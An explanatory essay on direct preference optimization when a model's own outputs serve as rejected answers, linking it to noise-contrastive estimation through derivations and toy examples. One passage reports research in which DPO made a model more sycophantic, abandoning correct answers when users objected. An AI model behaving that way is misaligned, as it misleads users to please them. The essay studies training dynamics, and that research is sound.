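# What a language model learns when its own outputs are the rejected examples in preference training

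## How preference training uses chosen and rejected answers

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers collect prompts, pair each with two answers, label one answer chosen and the other rejected, and adjust the model so that the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The answers may come from people or from models. Often the rejected answer is what the model in training would have written anyway, so developers don't need to find bad answers elsewhere.

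*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) includes one such pair. The prompt asks which form of transport is most popular with commuters in Southampton. The rejected answer, which the model itself produced, gives 55% for cars, 23% for public transport, 12% for bikes and 10% for walking, figures that look invented. The chosen answer opens with "I don't have access to current data" and then names buses as the historical favourite. After one round of training on pairs like this, the model answered the same question with a disclaimer about missing statistics and a description of the town's transport without percentages.

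A model trained on fifty thousand such pairs could learn several different lessons, and the Southampton pair fits all of them equally well. The model might learn to be honest by not stating figures without grounds, or it might learn only to open its answers with a disclaimer. The chosen answers in this case came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that its makers produced with OpenAI's API, so the model might also learn to write like OpenAI's models. And since every rejected answer is its own, it might learn to avoid whatever it used to write.

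### From a distribution over answers to supervised fine-tuning

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works through an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

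For every prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers, and the user sees one sample from it. The formulas below use logarithms because the probability of any individual answer is tiny. For example, if each token of a 200-token answer has probability one half, the whole answer has a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$. A model's prior distribution for a stage of training is the distribution it gave to answers before that stage.

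Supervised fine-tuning usually comes before preference training. Developers gather good answers and train the model to make them more probable, by minimising

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and the average runs over the training examples. The loss reaches its minimum when the model's distribution matches the distribution that the examples came from. Bad answers play no part in it. Fine-tuning on the chosen Southampton answer would raise that answer, and the invented percentages would lose ground only because probabilities must sum to one.

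### Direct preference optimization

Preference training brings the bad answer into the loss. The older way of doing this, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a separate reward model to human comparisons and then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. A penalty keeps the trained model near a frozen copy of its starting point, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward $r(x,y)$ minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has drifted from another:

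$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. The best policy (the usual word for a model regarded as a distribution over answers) under this objective has a known form: it is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Write $s(x,y)$ for the logarithm of an answer's density ratio, which is its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Solving for the reward then gives

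$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(s(x,y) + \log Z(x)\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is a normalising constant that nobody can compute in practice. But the standard model of pairwise choice, due to Bradley and Terry, puts the probability that $y_c$ beats $y_r$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only a difference of rewards enters, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO:

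$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(x,y_c) - s_\theta(x,y_r)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $s_\theta$ is the log-ratio $s$ for the model being trained. The term $s_\theta(x,y_c)$ measures how much more probable the chosen answer has become since training began, and $s_\theta(x,y_r)$ does the same for the rejected answer. The margin is their difference multiplied by $\beta$, and the loss falls as the margin grows.

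The gradient, which gives the direction of each training step, makes the mechanics plainer:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[w\left(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\right)\right], \qquad w = \sigma(-\text{margin})$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the first term inside the brackets raises the probability of the chosen answer and the second lowers that of the rejected one. The weight $w$ sets how strongly each pair affects the update. At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so every margin is zero and every weight is one half. As the margin for a pair grows, its weight shrinks towards zero and the pair has little further effect. If the margin becomes negative, the weight rises towards one. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight the model could degenerate.

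The setting $\beta$ determines how far training on a pair moves the model before the pair's weight becomes small. With $\beta = 1$, the weight falls to one tenth once the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one have grown to nine times their value under the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common choice, the odds have to grow by a factor of $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion. Because the change accumulates over tokens, cutting the probability of each token in a 200-token rejected answer by about a tenth is enough. Smaller values of $\beta$ still permit much larger departures from the reference.

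The loss depends on the two answers only through the margin. A model that makes the chosen answer ten times more likely and the rejected one ten times less likely therefore gets the same loss as a model that makes the chosen answer ten times less likely and the rejected one a thousand times less likely. Lambert reports in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of a textbook on training with human feedback, that both probabilities often fall in practice, the rejected one further. Researchers call the fall in the chosen answer's probability "likelihood displacement". The lost probability has to go to answers outside the pair, and the loss doesn't specify which ones.

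A small experiment by Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, shows how strongly the difference between the two answers can affect what a model learns. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO with three-heading answers chosen over two-heading answers raised it to 81, with nearly every word its own heading. Swapping the labels lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it about the same. The chosen answers had fewer headings than the model already wrote, so it was not copying them. It had learned from the contrast to write more headings, and it wrote far more than any answer in the data contained.

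DPO, one method of preference training, is still in regular use. For example, *Represented but misread* (2026) lists a DPO stage for the open models OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5.

### Four sources of rejected answers

In the original method, the reference model generates both answers and people pick the better one. Developers have since tried many other arrangements, which differ in the source of the rejected answer and the basis for rejecting it.

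The rejected answer may come from another model or from a person. In Geng and colleagues' delta learning method, one small model writes all the chosen answers and an even smaller model from the same family writes all the rejected ones, on the assumption that the larger of the two usually writes better answers.

The rejected answer may come unfiltered from the model in training and be paired with a chosen answer from another source, as in the Southampton pair. In self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), Chen and colleagues use the model's own answer as the rejected one without anyone checking it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) do the same in *SODA*, where a much stronger model supplies the chosen answers.

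Alternatively, the model may write several answers for a judge to rank. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) have the model score its own answers, then train it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one.

The remaining arrangement relies on a difference in prompts. In *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), a teacher model writes the chosen answers under instructions to play a certain character, and the student writes the rejected ones without those instructions. The teacher and student are different models, so the prompt is not the only difference. The safety data in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) isolates the prompt better, because the model itself wrote the refusals used as chosen answers, guided by a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). The developers preferred this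 method after comparing it with using refusals written by people.

When a judge ranks answers from a single model, the label depends on what each answer contains. In the other three arrangements, as these methods run them, an answer's source determines its label before anyone reads the text. Any feature that reveals the source, such as length, formatting or a stock opening phrase, then predicts the label, whether or not it relates to quality. Such a feature is a source cue. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) shows for a simplified policy that DPO can lower its loss through features that merely correlate with winning, as well as through those that made the answer win. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) argues that this danger is greater when all the pairs come from a few models than when they come from a large and varied pool.

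A model can learn more than style from the sources of its preference data. A slight difference spread over all the pairs can give the model a trait that no reader would find in any single pair. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model drops a correct answer when the user objects to it. In OLMo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during the DPO stage, although the training data contained no overt example of the behaviour. In about half of the pairs, the chosen answer came from Qwen3 32B, which gives in easily, and the rejected answer came from Qwen3 0.6B, which rarely does. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, while training on the same pairs with the labels reversed produced a rate of 0.6%. Fine-tuning on only the chosen answers from the full dataset raised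 the rate less than half as much as DPO did.

### Values, or distance from old habits

When the rejected answers are the model's own, the effect of training can be interpreted in two ways. The model may learn the values that the chosen answers express, in which case it stops inventing statistics about Southampton because it now favours answers that respect the limits of what it knows. Or it may learn little more than to move away from its prior distribution. In that case, it stops inventing statistics because training made its old habits less probable, and the honesty of the new answer is a by-product.

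To decide between them, we need some idea of what counts as learning a value. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) draw on the psychologist Milton Rokeach, who saw values as standards that guide action and show most clearly under challenge. They trained models with DPO on one value at a time, using 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values, and then tested the models in newly written scenarios where two values support different actions. Training on a value consistently moved models towards it, but also shifted them on other values in ways that the wording of the values hardly predicted.

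A workable definition is that a model has learned a value if it has come to favour a property in new situations, including those where source cues are absent or point the other way. Testing new situations matters because a cue and a value can favour exactly the same answers throughout training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

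Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that training Anthropic's Claude models on scenarios resembling a test of unethical behaviour lowered the failure rate on that test without improving behaviour on separate, broader measures. The experiments mostly used supervised fine-tuning, so they are not evidence about DPO in particular. But they show why a good score on a test that resembles the training data is weak evidence that a model has learned a value.

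The definition suggests two ways to check the Southampton model. One is to ask for a figure the model knows. If it has learned to be honest about its knowledge, it should give the figure, but if it has learned a disclaimer, it would give the disclaimer anyway. The other is to ask questions that the model already answered with suitable care before training. Those answers should stay the same if it learned honesty, but may change if training pushed it away from its habits in general.

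The distance reading needs some tightening before anyone can test it, because distance is not a direction. Take a prior with only four possible answers to the Southampton question, and three policies that training might produce:

| Answer | Prior | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invents percentages | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Admits it lacks data | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
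| Refuses to discuss transport | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Invents a survey to cite | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

All three policies have moved equally far from the prior, with a KL divergence of $0.6\ln 7$, or about 1.17, but one now gives honest answers, one gives useless answers and one gives more elaborate lies. With thousands of possible answers, there are far more policies at any given distance. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) relies on the same distinction between distance and direction. It holds different fine-tuning methods to the same limit on drift from a reference model and compares the directions of their updates.

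Moving away from the rejected answers rules out some directions of change but doesn't determine which one the model takes, so something else must. The most defensible form of the distance reading is probably that the chosen answers do little more than mark the model's old habits as rejected, and that the probability taken from those habits goes to whatever the prior already ranked next. An experiment could test this by keeping the rejected answers and replacing the chosen ones with answers that are just as unlike the model's own but lack the value in question. The trained model should come out much the same if the distance reading is right, and different if the model was learning the value.

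## Noise-contrastive estimation: learning a distribution by telling it from another

Statisticians worked out what a model learns from contrasting two sets of examples well before anyone trained language models on preferences. In noise-contrastive estimation (NCE), a model learns a distribution by training as a classifier that tells samples of that distribution from samples of a known "noise" distribution. The noise samples correspond roughly to the rejected answers in preference training, and under ideal conditions statisticians can derive exactly how they affect what the model learns.

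The method began as a way to fit the many statistical models that assign a score to each possible observation but not a probability. Turning the scores into probabilities requires dividing them by their sum over all possible observations, called the partition function $Z$, and for images or sentences that sum usually takes far too long to compute. The standard way to fit a model is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. (Supervised fine-tuning is maximum likelihood applied to answers.) Maximum likelihood fails without $Z$, because raising every score at once makes the data look more probable, without limit.

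In *Noise-contrastive estimation* (2010), Gutmann and Hyvärinen proposed fitting such models by classification instead. They gave the full theory in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (2012).

### The classifier and the density ratio

Mix samples from the data distribution $p_d$ with samples from a noise distribution $p_n$, using $\nu$ noise samples for each data sample. Now pick a sample $u$ from the mixture. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it came from the data is $p_d(u)/(p_d(u)+\nu p_n(u))$. We know $p_n$, since we chose it, but we don't know $p_d$. Gutmann and Hyvärinen put the model $p_\theta$ in its place:

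$$h_\theta(u) = \frac{p_\theta(u)}{p_\theta(u)+\nu\,p_n(u)}$$

This classifier has no parameters besides the model's, so its guesses can improve only if the model improves. Training maximises the log-probability of the correct labels:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{u\sim p_d}\left[\log h_\theta(u)\right] + \nu\,\mathbb{E}_{u\sim p_n}\left[\log\left(1-h_\theta(u)\right)\right]$$

To find the best classifier, look at one possible observation $u$ at a time. It contributes $p_d(u)\log h + \nu p_n(u)\log(1-h)$ to the objective. Setting the derivative with respect to $h$ to zero gives

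$$\frac{h(u)}{1-h(u)} = \frac{p_d(u)}{\nu\,p_n(u)}$$

The best classifier's odds are therefore the density ratio of data to noise, divided by the known number $\nu$. Multiplying the odds by $\nu p_n(u)$ recovers $p_d(u)$. Since $h_\theta$ contains the model, it can match these odds everywhere only if $p_\theta = p_d$. Gutmann and Hyvärinen prove that the objective has no other extremum, as long as $p_n$ is nonzero wherever $p_d$ is. The model's probabilities don't have to be constrained to sum to one, because they do so at the optimum.

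For example, with the four answers to the Southampton question, let the noise be the model's prior and the data follow Policy A, which mostly responds that it lacks figures. With a thousand samples from each, the expected counts are as follows.

| Answer | Data samples | Noise samples | Best classifier $h$ | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invents percentages | 100 | 700 | 0.125 | 1/7 |
| Admits it lacks data | 700 | 100 | 0.875 | 7 |
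| Refuses to discuss transport | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Invents a survey to cite | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 1 |

Multiplying each ratio by its noise probability gives the data probability, which is $0.7 \times 1/7 = 0.1$ for invented percentages, $0.1 \times 7 = 0.7$ for admissions, and $0.1$ for each of the other two.

If we replace the noise with a uniform distribution, which gives each answer a probability of 0.25, the ratios change to 0.4 for invented percentages and 2.8 for admissions. Multiplying them by 0.25 still gives 0.1 and 0.7, so the result doesn't depend on the noise. If we instead keep the prior as noise and draw the data from Policy B, the classifier learns that refusals indicate data, and the model learns to refuse. So in the ideal case, a model trained against its old habits learns to match the data distribution rather than merely moving away from those habits.

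The noise must cover the data here too. If the noise never contained a refusal, any refusal would be recognisable as data whatever probability the model gave it, so comparing data with noise could not show how common refusals are.

### Noise that is too easy

All of this assumes unlimited samples. With a limited number, the noise still doesn't change what the model is aiming at, but it has a large effect on how close the model gets. The gradient of the objective explains why:

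$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{p_d}\left[(1-h_\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta\right] - \nu\,\mathbb{E}_{p_n}\left[h_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta\right]$$

Training weights each sample in proportion to the classifier's error on it. If the noise consists of random strings of words, a model that has learned a little grammar can already separate them from real answers almost perfectly, so the weights on both real and noise samples fall close to zero. Whether the real answers are honest about their statistics hardly affects the score, so the model gets little training signal to learn it. Goodfellow (2014), in *On Distinguishability Criteria for Estimating Generative Models*, observes that models trained against overly simple noise often underfit badly.

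Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes (2022), in *Statistical applications of contrastive learning*, explain the same problem through the shape of the loss. When data and noise are very different, many classifiers do about equally well, so the loss is nearly flat around its minimum, and that minimum is hard to locate from a finite sample. In their example, data from a ten-dimensional Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) are contrasted with Gaussian noise, and the loss gets flatter as the noise gets wider. One remedy they review is to place a chain of intermediate distributions between data and noise, so that neighbours differ only slightly, then learn the density ratio between each pair of neighbours and multiply the ratios.

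Using more noise samples also helps. Gutmann and Hyvärinen show that the choice of noise matters less as $\nu$ grows, and that for a normalised model, one whose probabilities always sum to one, the error approaches that of maximum likelihood. In their simulations with four mixed signals, increasing the number of noise samples per data sample from one to ten cut the squared error by 53%, and increasing it from ten to a hundred cut the error by a further 18%.

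They also suggest making the noise resemble the data in some respect, for example by fitting a preliminary model to the data and using its samples as the noise. The procedure can repeat, with each fitted model supplying the noise for the next. Gutmann and colleagues recount that this gave more accurate estimates than fixed noise in the 2010 simulations. At the start of each round, the noise already has every property of the data that the model has captured, so a classifier can succeed only by finding properties that the model has missed. This is probably the best argument from statistics for training a model against its own output, and self-play fine-tuning follows much the same pattern.

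### The best noise is not the data

Noise with the same distribution as the data works reasonably well, though it isn't necessarily the best choice. Gutmann and Hyvärinen calculate that the variance of the estimate is then $1+1/\nu$ times that of maximum likelihood for a normalised model, where $\nu$ is the number of noise samples per data sample. The variance is double with equal numbers of samples, but only 10% higher with ten noise samples per data sample. Generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce samples that another can't tell from real ones, encouraged the view that noise should be as close to the data as possible, on the grounds that a model learns more from a harder discrimination.

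But it isn't the best choice. Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022), in *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think*, looked for the noise that minimises the estimation error for a fixed total number of samples. For a Gaussian with unknown variance, and with the noise restricted to Gaussians as well, the best noise had 3.84 times the variance of the data. Without that restriction, the best noise wasn't Gaussian at all. For a model with a single unknown parameter $\theta$, they derive the formula

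$$p_n^{\text{best}}(u) \propto p_d(u)\,\left|\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log p_\theta(u)\right|$$

which holds in two limits, when nearly all the samples are noise and when the noise differs only slightly from the data. The second factor measures how sensitive the probability of $u$ is to the parameter. Good noise therefore falls on observations that are common in the data and whose probability depends heavily on the thing we are trying to find out.

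In the Southampton example, suppose we already know that refusals and invented surveys each make up a tenth of the data, and we only want to learn how the other 80% divides between invented percentages and admissions. The best noise under the formula is split equally between these two answers, with no refusals or surveys. When noise samples are plentiful, the error in excess of maximum likelihood is proportional to the sum of $1/p_n$ over the two answers. That sum is 4 for the best noise, 8 for uniform noise and about 11.4 for noise that copies the data. Noise from the model's prior also gives 11.4, because it has the same two probabilities swapped.

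How informative a rejected answer is depends largely on whether it differs from the chosen one in ways the model has yet to learn. A model's own answers are not automatically the most informative, nor are answers that closely resemble the chosen ones. Chehab and colleagues also found that using equal numbers of data and noise samples, a common default, is optimal when the noise distribution equals the data distribution, but not in general.

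However, we can't compute the best noise directly from the formula, because the formula contains the data distribution, which the method is supposed to find. Chehab and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, and Martino (2026), in *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling*, still describes the optimal choice as not straightforward to characterise for standard NCE.

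### Many prompts, and ranking instead of classifying

When a model scores answers to many prompts, each prompt $x$ has its own partition function $Z(x)$. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, asked whether NCE still recovers the right distribution in this setting. They compared two versions. The binary version judges one answer at a time, as above, and estimates a single normalising constant for all prompts. The ranking version takes the real answer $y_0$ together with $K$ noise answers to the same prompt and asks which one is real. It maximises the average of

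$$\log\frac{\exp(\bar s(x,y_0))}{\sum_{k=0}^{K}\exp(\bar s(x,y_k))}, \qquad \bar s(x,y) = \text{score}(x,y) - \log p_n(y)$$

All the answers in the fraction share the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels, as it did in the derivation of DPO. With $K=1$, the expression becomes $\log\sigma(\bar s(x,y_0)-\bar s(x,y_1))$, which has the form of the DPO loss at $\beta=1$ with the noise distribution in place of the reference model.

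Ma and Collins prove that the ranking version converges to the correct distribution for any number of noise answers, even one. The binary version is guaranteed to do so only if the partition function is the same for every prompt or the model is flexible enough to account for the differences.

They give a small example of how the binary version can fail. There are two equally common prompts with two possible answers each. The model has one parameter for the first answer to the first prompt and another shared by the other three combinations. Their true values are 1 and 3, so the first prompt's answers have probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, and the second prompt's answers have 1/2 each. The binary version has to represent the probabilities 3/4, 1/2 and 1/2 with a single value of the shared parameter, which comes out as their average, 7/12. It therefore estimates the odds of the first prompt's two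 answers as 1/4 to 7/12, or 3/7, when the true odds are 1/3. More data doesn't correct the error. The ranking version avoids it because it never compares answers across prompts.

In practice, the binary version did better than this example might suggest. Ma and Collins trained networks to predict words in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and measured their perplexity (lower is better). With 1,600 noise words per real word, their largest network scored 75.9 with the binary version, 77.5 with ranking and 78.4 with maximum likelihood. They suggest that the networks were flexible enough to keep their partition functions roughly constant without being explicitly trained to. When Ma and Collins added a penalty to encourage this, ranking improved to 75.0, slightly better than binary at 75.7.

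Language models trained on preferences don't have this problem, because they normalise their scores at every token. $Z(x)$ therefore equals one for every prompt, and both versions are consistent. Normalisation also determines whether a model's own samples contribute anything when they serve as the noise.

### When the noise is a copy of the model

Goodfellow extended the idea of using a preliminary model as noise. His method, self-contrastive estimation, replaces the noise distribution with a fresh copy of the model after every training step. He proved that the expected gradient is then half the gradient of maximum likelihood.

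Write $p_m$ for the model and $p_g$ for the copy, with equal numbers of data and noise samples. The objective is

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{p_d}\left[\log\frac{p_m}{p_m+p_g}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{p_g}\left[\log\frac{p_g}{p_m+p_g}\right]$$

At the moment of copying, $p_m$ and $p_g$ are equal, so both fractions equal one half. We can substitute that value only after differentiating $V$, because the copy $p_g$ stays frozen while $\theta$ changes and the derivative must act on $p_m$ alone. Substituting it earlier would make $V$ a constant with no gradient.

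Start with the noise term. Its numerator $p_g$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, which leaves the denominator:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_g}\left[\log\frac{p_g}{p_m+p_g}\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{p_g}\left[\frac{\nabla_\theta p_m}{p_m+p_g}\right]$$

Since $\nabla_\theta p_m = p_m\nabla_\theta\log p_m$, the fraction equals $\frac{p_m}{p_m+p_g}\nabla_\theta\log p_m$. The derivative is now done, so we can set $p_m=p_g$, and the first factor becomes one half. This leaves

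$$-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{p_m}\left[\nabla_\theta\log p_m\right] = -\tfrac12\sum_u p_m(u)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_m(u) = -\tfrac12\,\nabla_\theta\sum_u p_m(u) = -\tfrac12\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always sum to one, so their sum can't change, and the noise term vanishes. The same steps applied to the data term give

$$\nabla_\theta V = \mathbb{E}_{p_d}\left[\nabla_\theta\log p_m - \tfrac12\nabla_\theta\log p_m\right] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{p_d}\left[\nabla_\theta\log p_m\right]$$

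That is half the gradient of maximum likelihood, and a larger step size makes up for the half.

We can check this on the Southampton prior. Suppose each answer has its own adjustable score, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. Raising the score for admitting a lack of data changes the log-probability of an admission at a rate of $1-0.1=0.9$ and that of every other answer at a rate of $-0.1$. Admissions make up 10% of the model's own samples, so the average rate over them is $0.1\times0.9-0.9\times0.1=0$. They make up 70% of the data, so the average rate there is $0.7\times0.9-0.3\times0.1=0.6$. The gradient for this score is half of that, 0.3, and comes entirely from the data.

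The noise term cancels on average, but in any one batch of samples it will be a little above or below zero. This adds some random variation to the training step but no information about the data.

It also depends on the model being normalised. Gutmann and colleagues give a simpler version of the proof that covers models with an unknown partition function. For these models, the average over the model's own samples estimates the gradient of $\log Z$, which maximum likelihood needs and can't otherwise obtain. The contrast with those samples is essential because it prevents the model from raising all its scores together. A language model already has its normalising constant, so it doesn't need samples for this purpose. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, treat maximum likelihood as one of a family of learning methods with a shared contrastive structure.

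The other condition is that the copy is fresh. Suppose training has moved the model to 0.4 for invented percentages and 0.4 for admissions, with 0.1 for each of the others, while the noise still comes from the original prior. The gradient for the admission score is now about 0.112, of which 0.094 comes from the noise term, which uses the old samples. As Gutmann and colleagues point out, reusing an old copy is still valid, because it is ordinary NCE with fixed noise and has the same optimum, but the steps no longer follow the likelihood gradient. Likewise, in DPO on unfiltered answers, the rejected side cancels in the same way only while the model still matches its reference.

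The objective in self-contrastive estimation also never improves. Each time the noise is replaced with a new copy of the model, the classifier assigns a probability of one half to every sample, so the value returns to $-2\log 2$, or about $-1.39$. With the fixed prior as noise, the value in the example could rise to about $-0.88$ as the model learned to match the data. The self-contrastive model can still learn while the value stays constant, because each step has its own objective and the gradients from successive steps together move the model toward the data.

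Contrasting a model with its own samples adds no target beyond the data. On average, each step has the same effect as supervised fine-tuning on the same data at half the step size. The model's previously common answers become rarer because the data make other answers more probable, and its own samples add no separate push away from those answers. The distance reading fails in this special case, since different data would move the same model, with the same noise, toward a different distribution.

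The result supports the other reading less than it may seem to, because the target is the whole distribution of the data, including any source cues in the chosen answers. Using the model's own samples as the rejected answers can't separate those cues from honesty. That would require data that includes honest answers without the cues.

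## What the model's own unfiltered answers add

When a model trains against fresh samples of its own output, the effects of those samples cancel out on average, so only the data change the model. DPO with unfiltered, self-generated rejections starts the same way. But developers usually sample the rejected answers once and train on them for many steps, so the model changes while the rejected answers stay the same. By the end of training, those answers can have a large effect on the result.

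A version of the Southampton question with three possible answers is enough to follow the calculation. A stronger model, the teacher, writes the chosen answers.

| Answer | Model before training | Teacher | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents percentages | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2/3 |
| Names buses, without figures | 0.3 | 0.4 | 4/3 |
| Opens by admitting it lacks current data | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |

The chosen answers come from a distribution $p$ and the rejected answers from a distribution $q$. Here the rejected answers are the model's own, so $q$ equals the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

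### The first step

Before training starts, every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of one half, so the DPO gradient reduces to

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\right] - \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\right]\Big)$$

If the rejected answers are unfiltered samples from the reference model, $q$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the same distribution at this point. The second average is then zero for the same reason as the noise term in Goodfellow's proof, which is that probabilities always sum to one. This leaves

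$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\right] = \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{SFT}}$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the expected first update is one-twentieth of the supervised fine-tuning update and points in the same direction. If each answer in the example has its own adjustable score, both methods change the scores in proportion to $p-\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is $(-0.2,\ 0.1,\ 0.1)$. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales gradients by their recent magnitude, which reduces the effect of the difference in size.

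The cancellation fails if a judge picks which of the model's samples to reject, since the rejected answers then no longer follow $\pi_\theta$. The chosen and rejected answers don't have to be independent at the first step, because every pair has the same weight. Independence matters from the second step on, when a pair's weight depends on both of its answers.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove an approximate version that covers later steps too, and setting the model equal to the reference in their proof gives the exact result above. They keep the chosen answers fixed and have the model write new rejected answers throughout training. By approximating the weight as a straight line around one half, they obtain

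$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(L_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

DPO with rejected answers continually resampled from the current model is roughly supervised fine-tuning with a weak pull back towards the reference model. This approximation holds only while margins are small, and it omits a correction, of the same order as the pull, that reduces the influence of chosen answers that have already gained probability. The pull and the correction both slow the model's departure from the reference. If the model matched the teacher exactly, the chosen and rejected answers would have the same distribution and only a pull back towards the reference would remain, so the model should settle slightly short of the teacher.

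Pan and colleagues tested the prediction on an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. The starting model scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a judge model to compare answers with a baseline's and corrects for length. Supervised fine-tuning on the best answers to the UltraFeedback prompts raised the score to 35.8, and DPO, which trained the model to prefer those answers to its own fresh ones, raised it to 37.6. With a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, the scores were 18.7 and 19.0. The two methods also scored within one point of each other on four other benchmarks. DPO was ahead in nine of the ten comparisons, so it may have a small benefit, although each score is an average of only three runs. These benchmarks mostly measure ability, so similar scores don't establish that the two models learned the same values.

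### Rejected answers from an older copy

Rejected answers often predate the model that trains on them. For example, a developer may sample them from one model, fine-tune that model on the chosen answers, and then start DPO. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Differential Information* that it is common practice to fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers first.

We can write the effect on the first update in terms of KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its value depends on which distribution comes first. The penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback puts the new model first, which, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), heavily penalises the model for giving substantial probability to answers that were improbable under the reference. With the new model second, the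 penalty is large when the model gives too little probability to answers that were common under the other distribution.

Supervised fine-tuning uses this second order. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) notes that maximising the probability of the chosen answers is equivalent to minimising $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. Only the $\log\pi_\theta$ term depends on the parameters, so the gradient of this divergence is $-\mathbb{E}_p[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]$, a standard result that *APO* (2025) also gives.

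Now let the rejected answers come from an older copy $q_0$, while training starts from a later model that also serves as the reference. All weights are still one half. Applying the standard gradient to both averages gives an identity worked out here rather than taken from a paper:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(q_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\Big)$$

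The first update therefore moves the model towards the teacher and away from its older copy. Distance from the prior is part of the objective. If the copy is fresh, $\mathrm{KL}(q_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ is at its minimum of zero, where its gradient is also zero, so the update is the same as in supervised fine-tuning.

The extra term matters most when the model already matches the teacher. Suppose fine-tuning has brought the model to the teacher's probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, while the rejected answers still come from the original model. More supervised fine-tuning would change nothing on average, but DPO would still change the scores in proportion to $p-q_0$, or $(-0.2,\ 0.1,\ 0.1)$, just as it would for the original model. This would push the model past the teacher.

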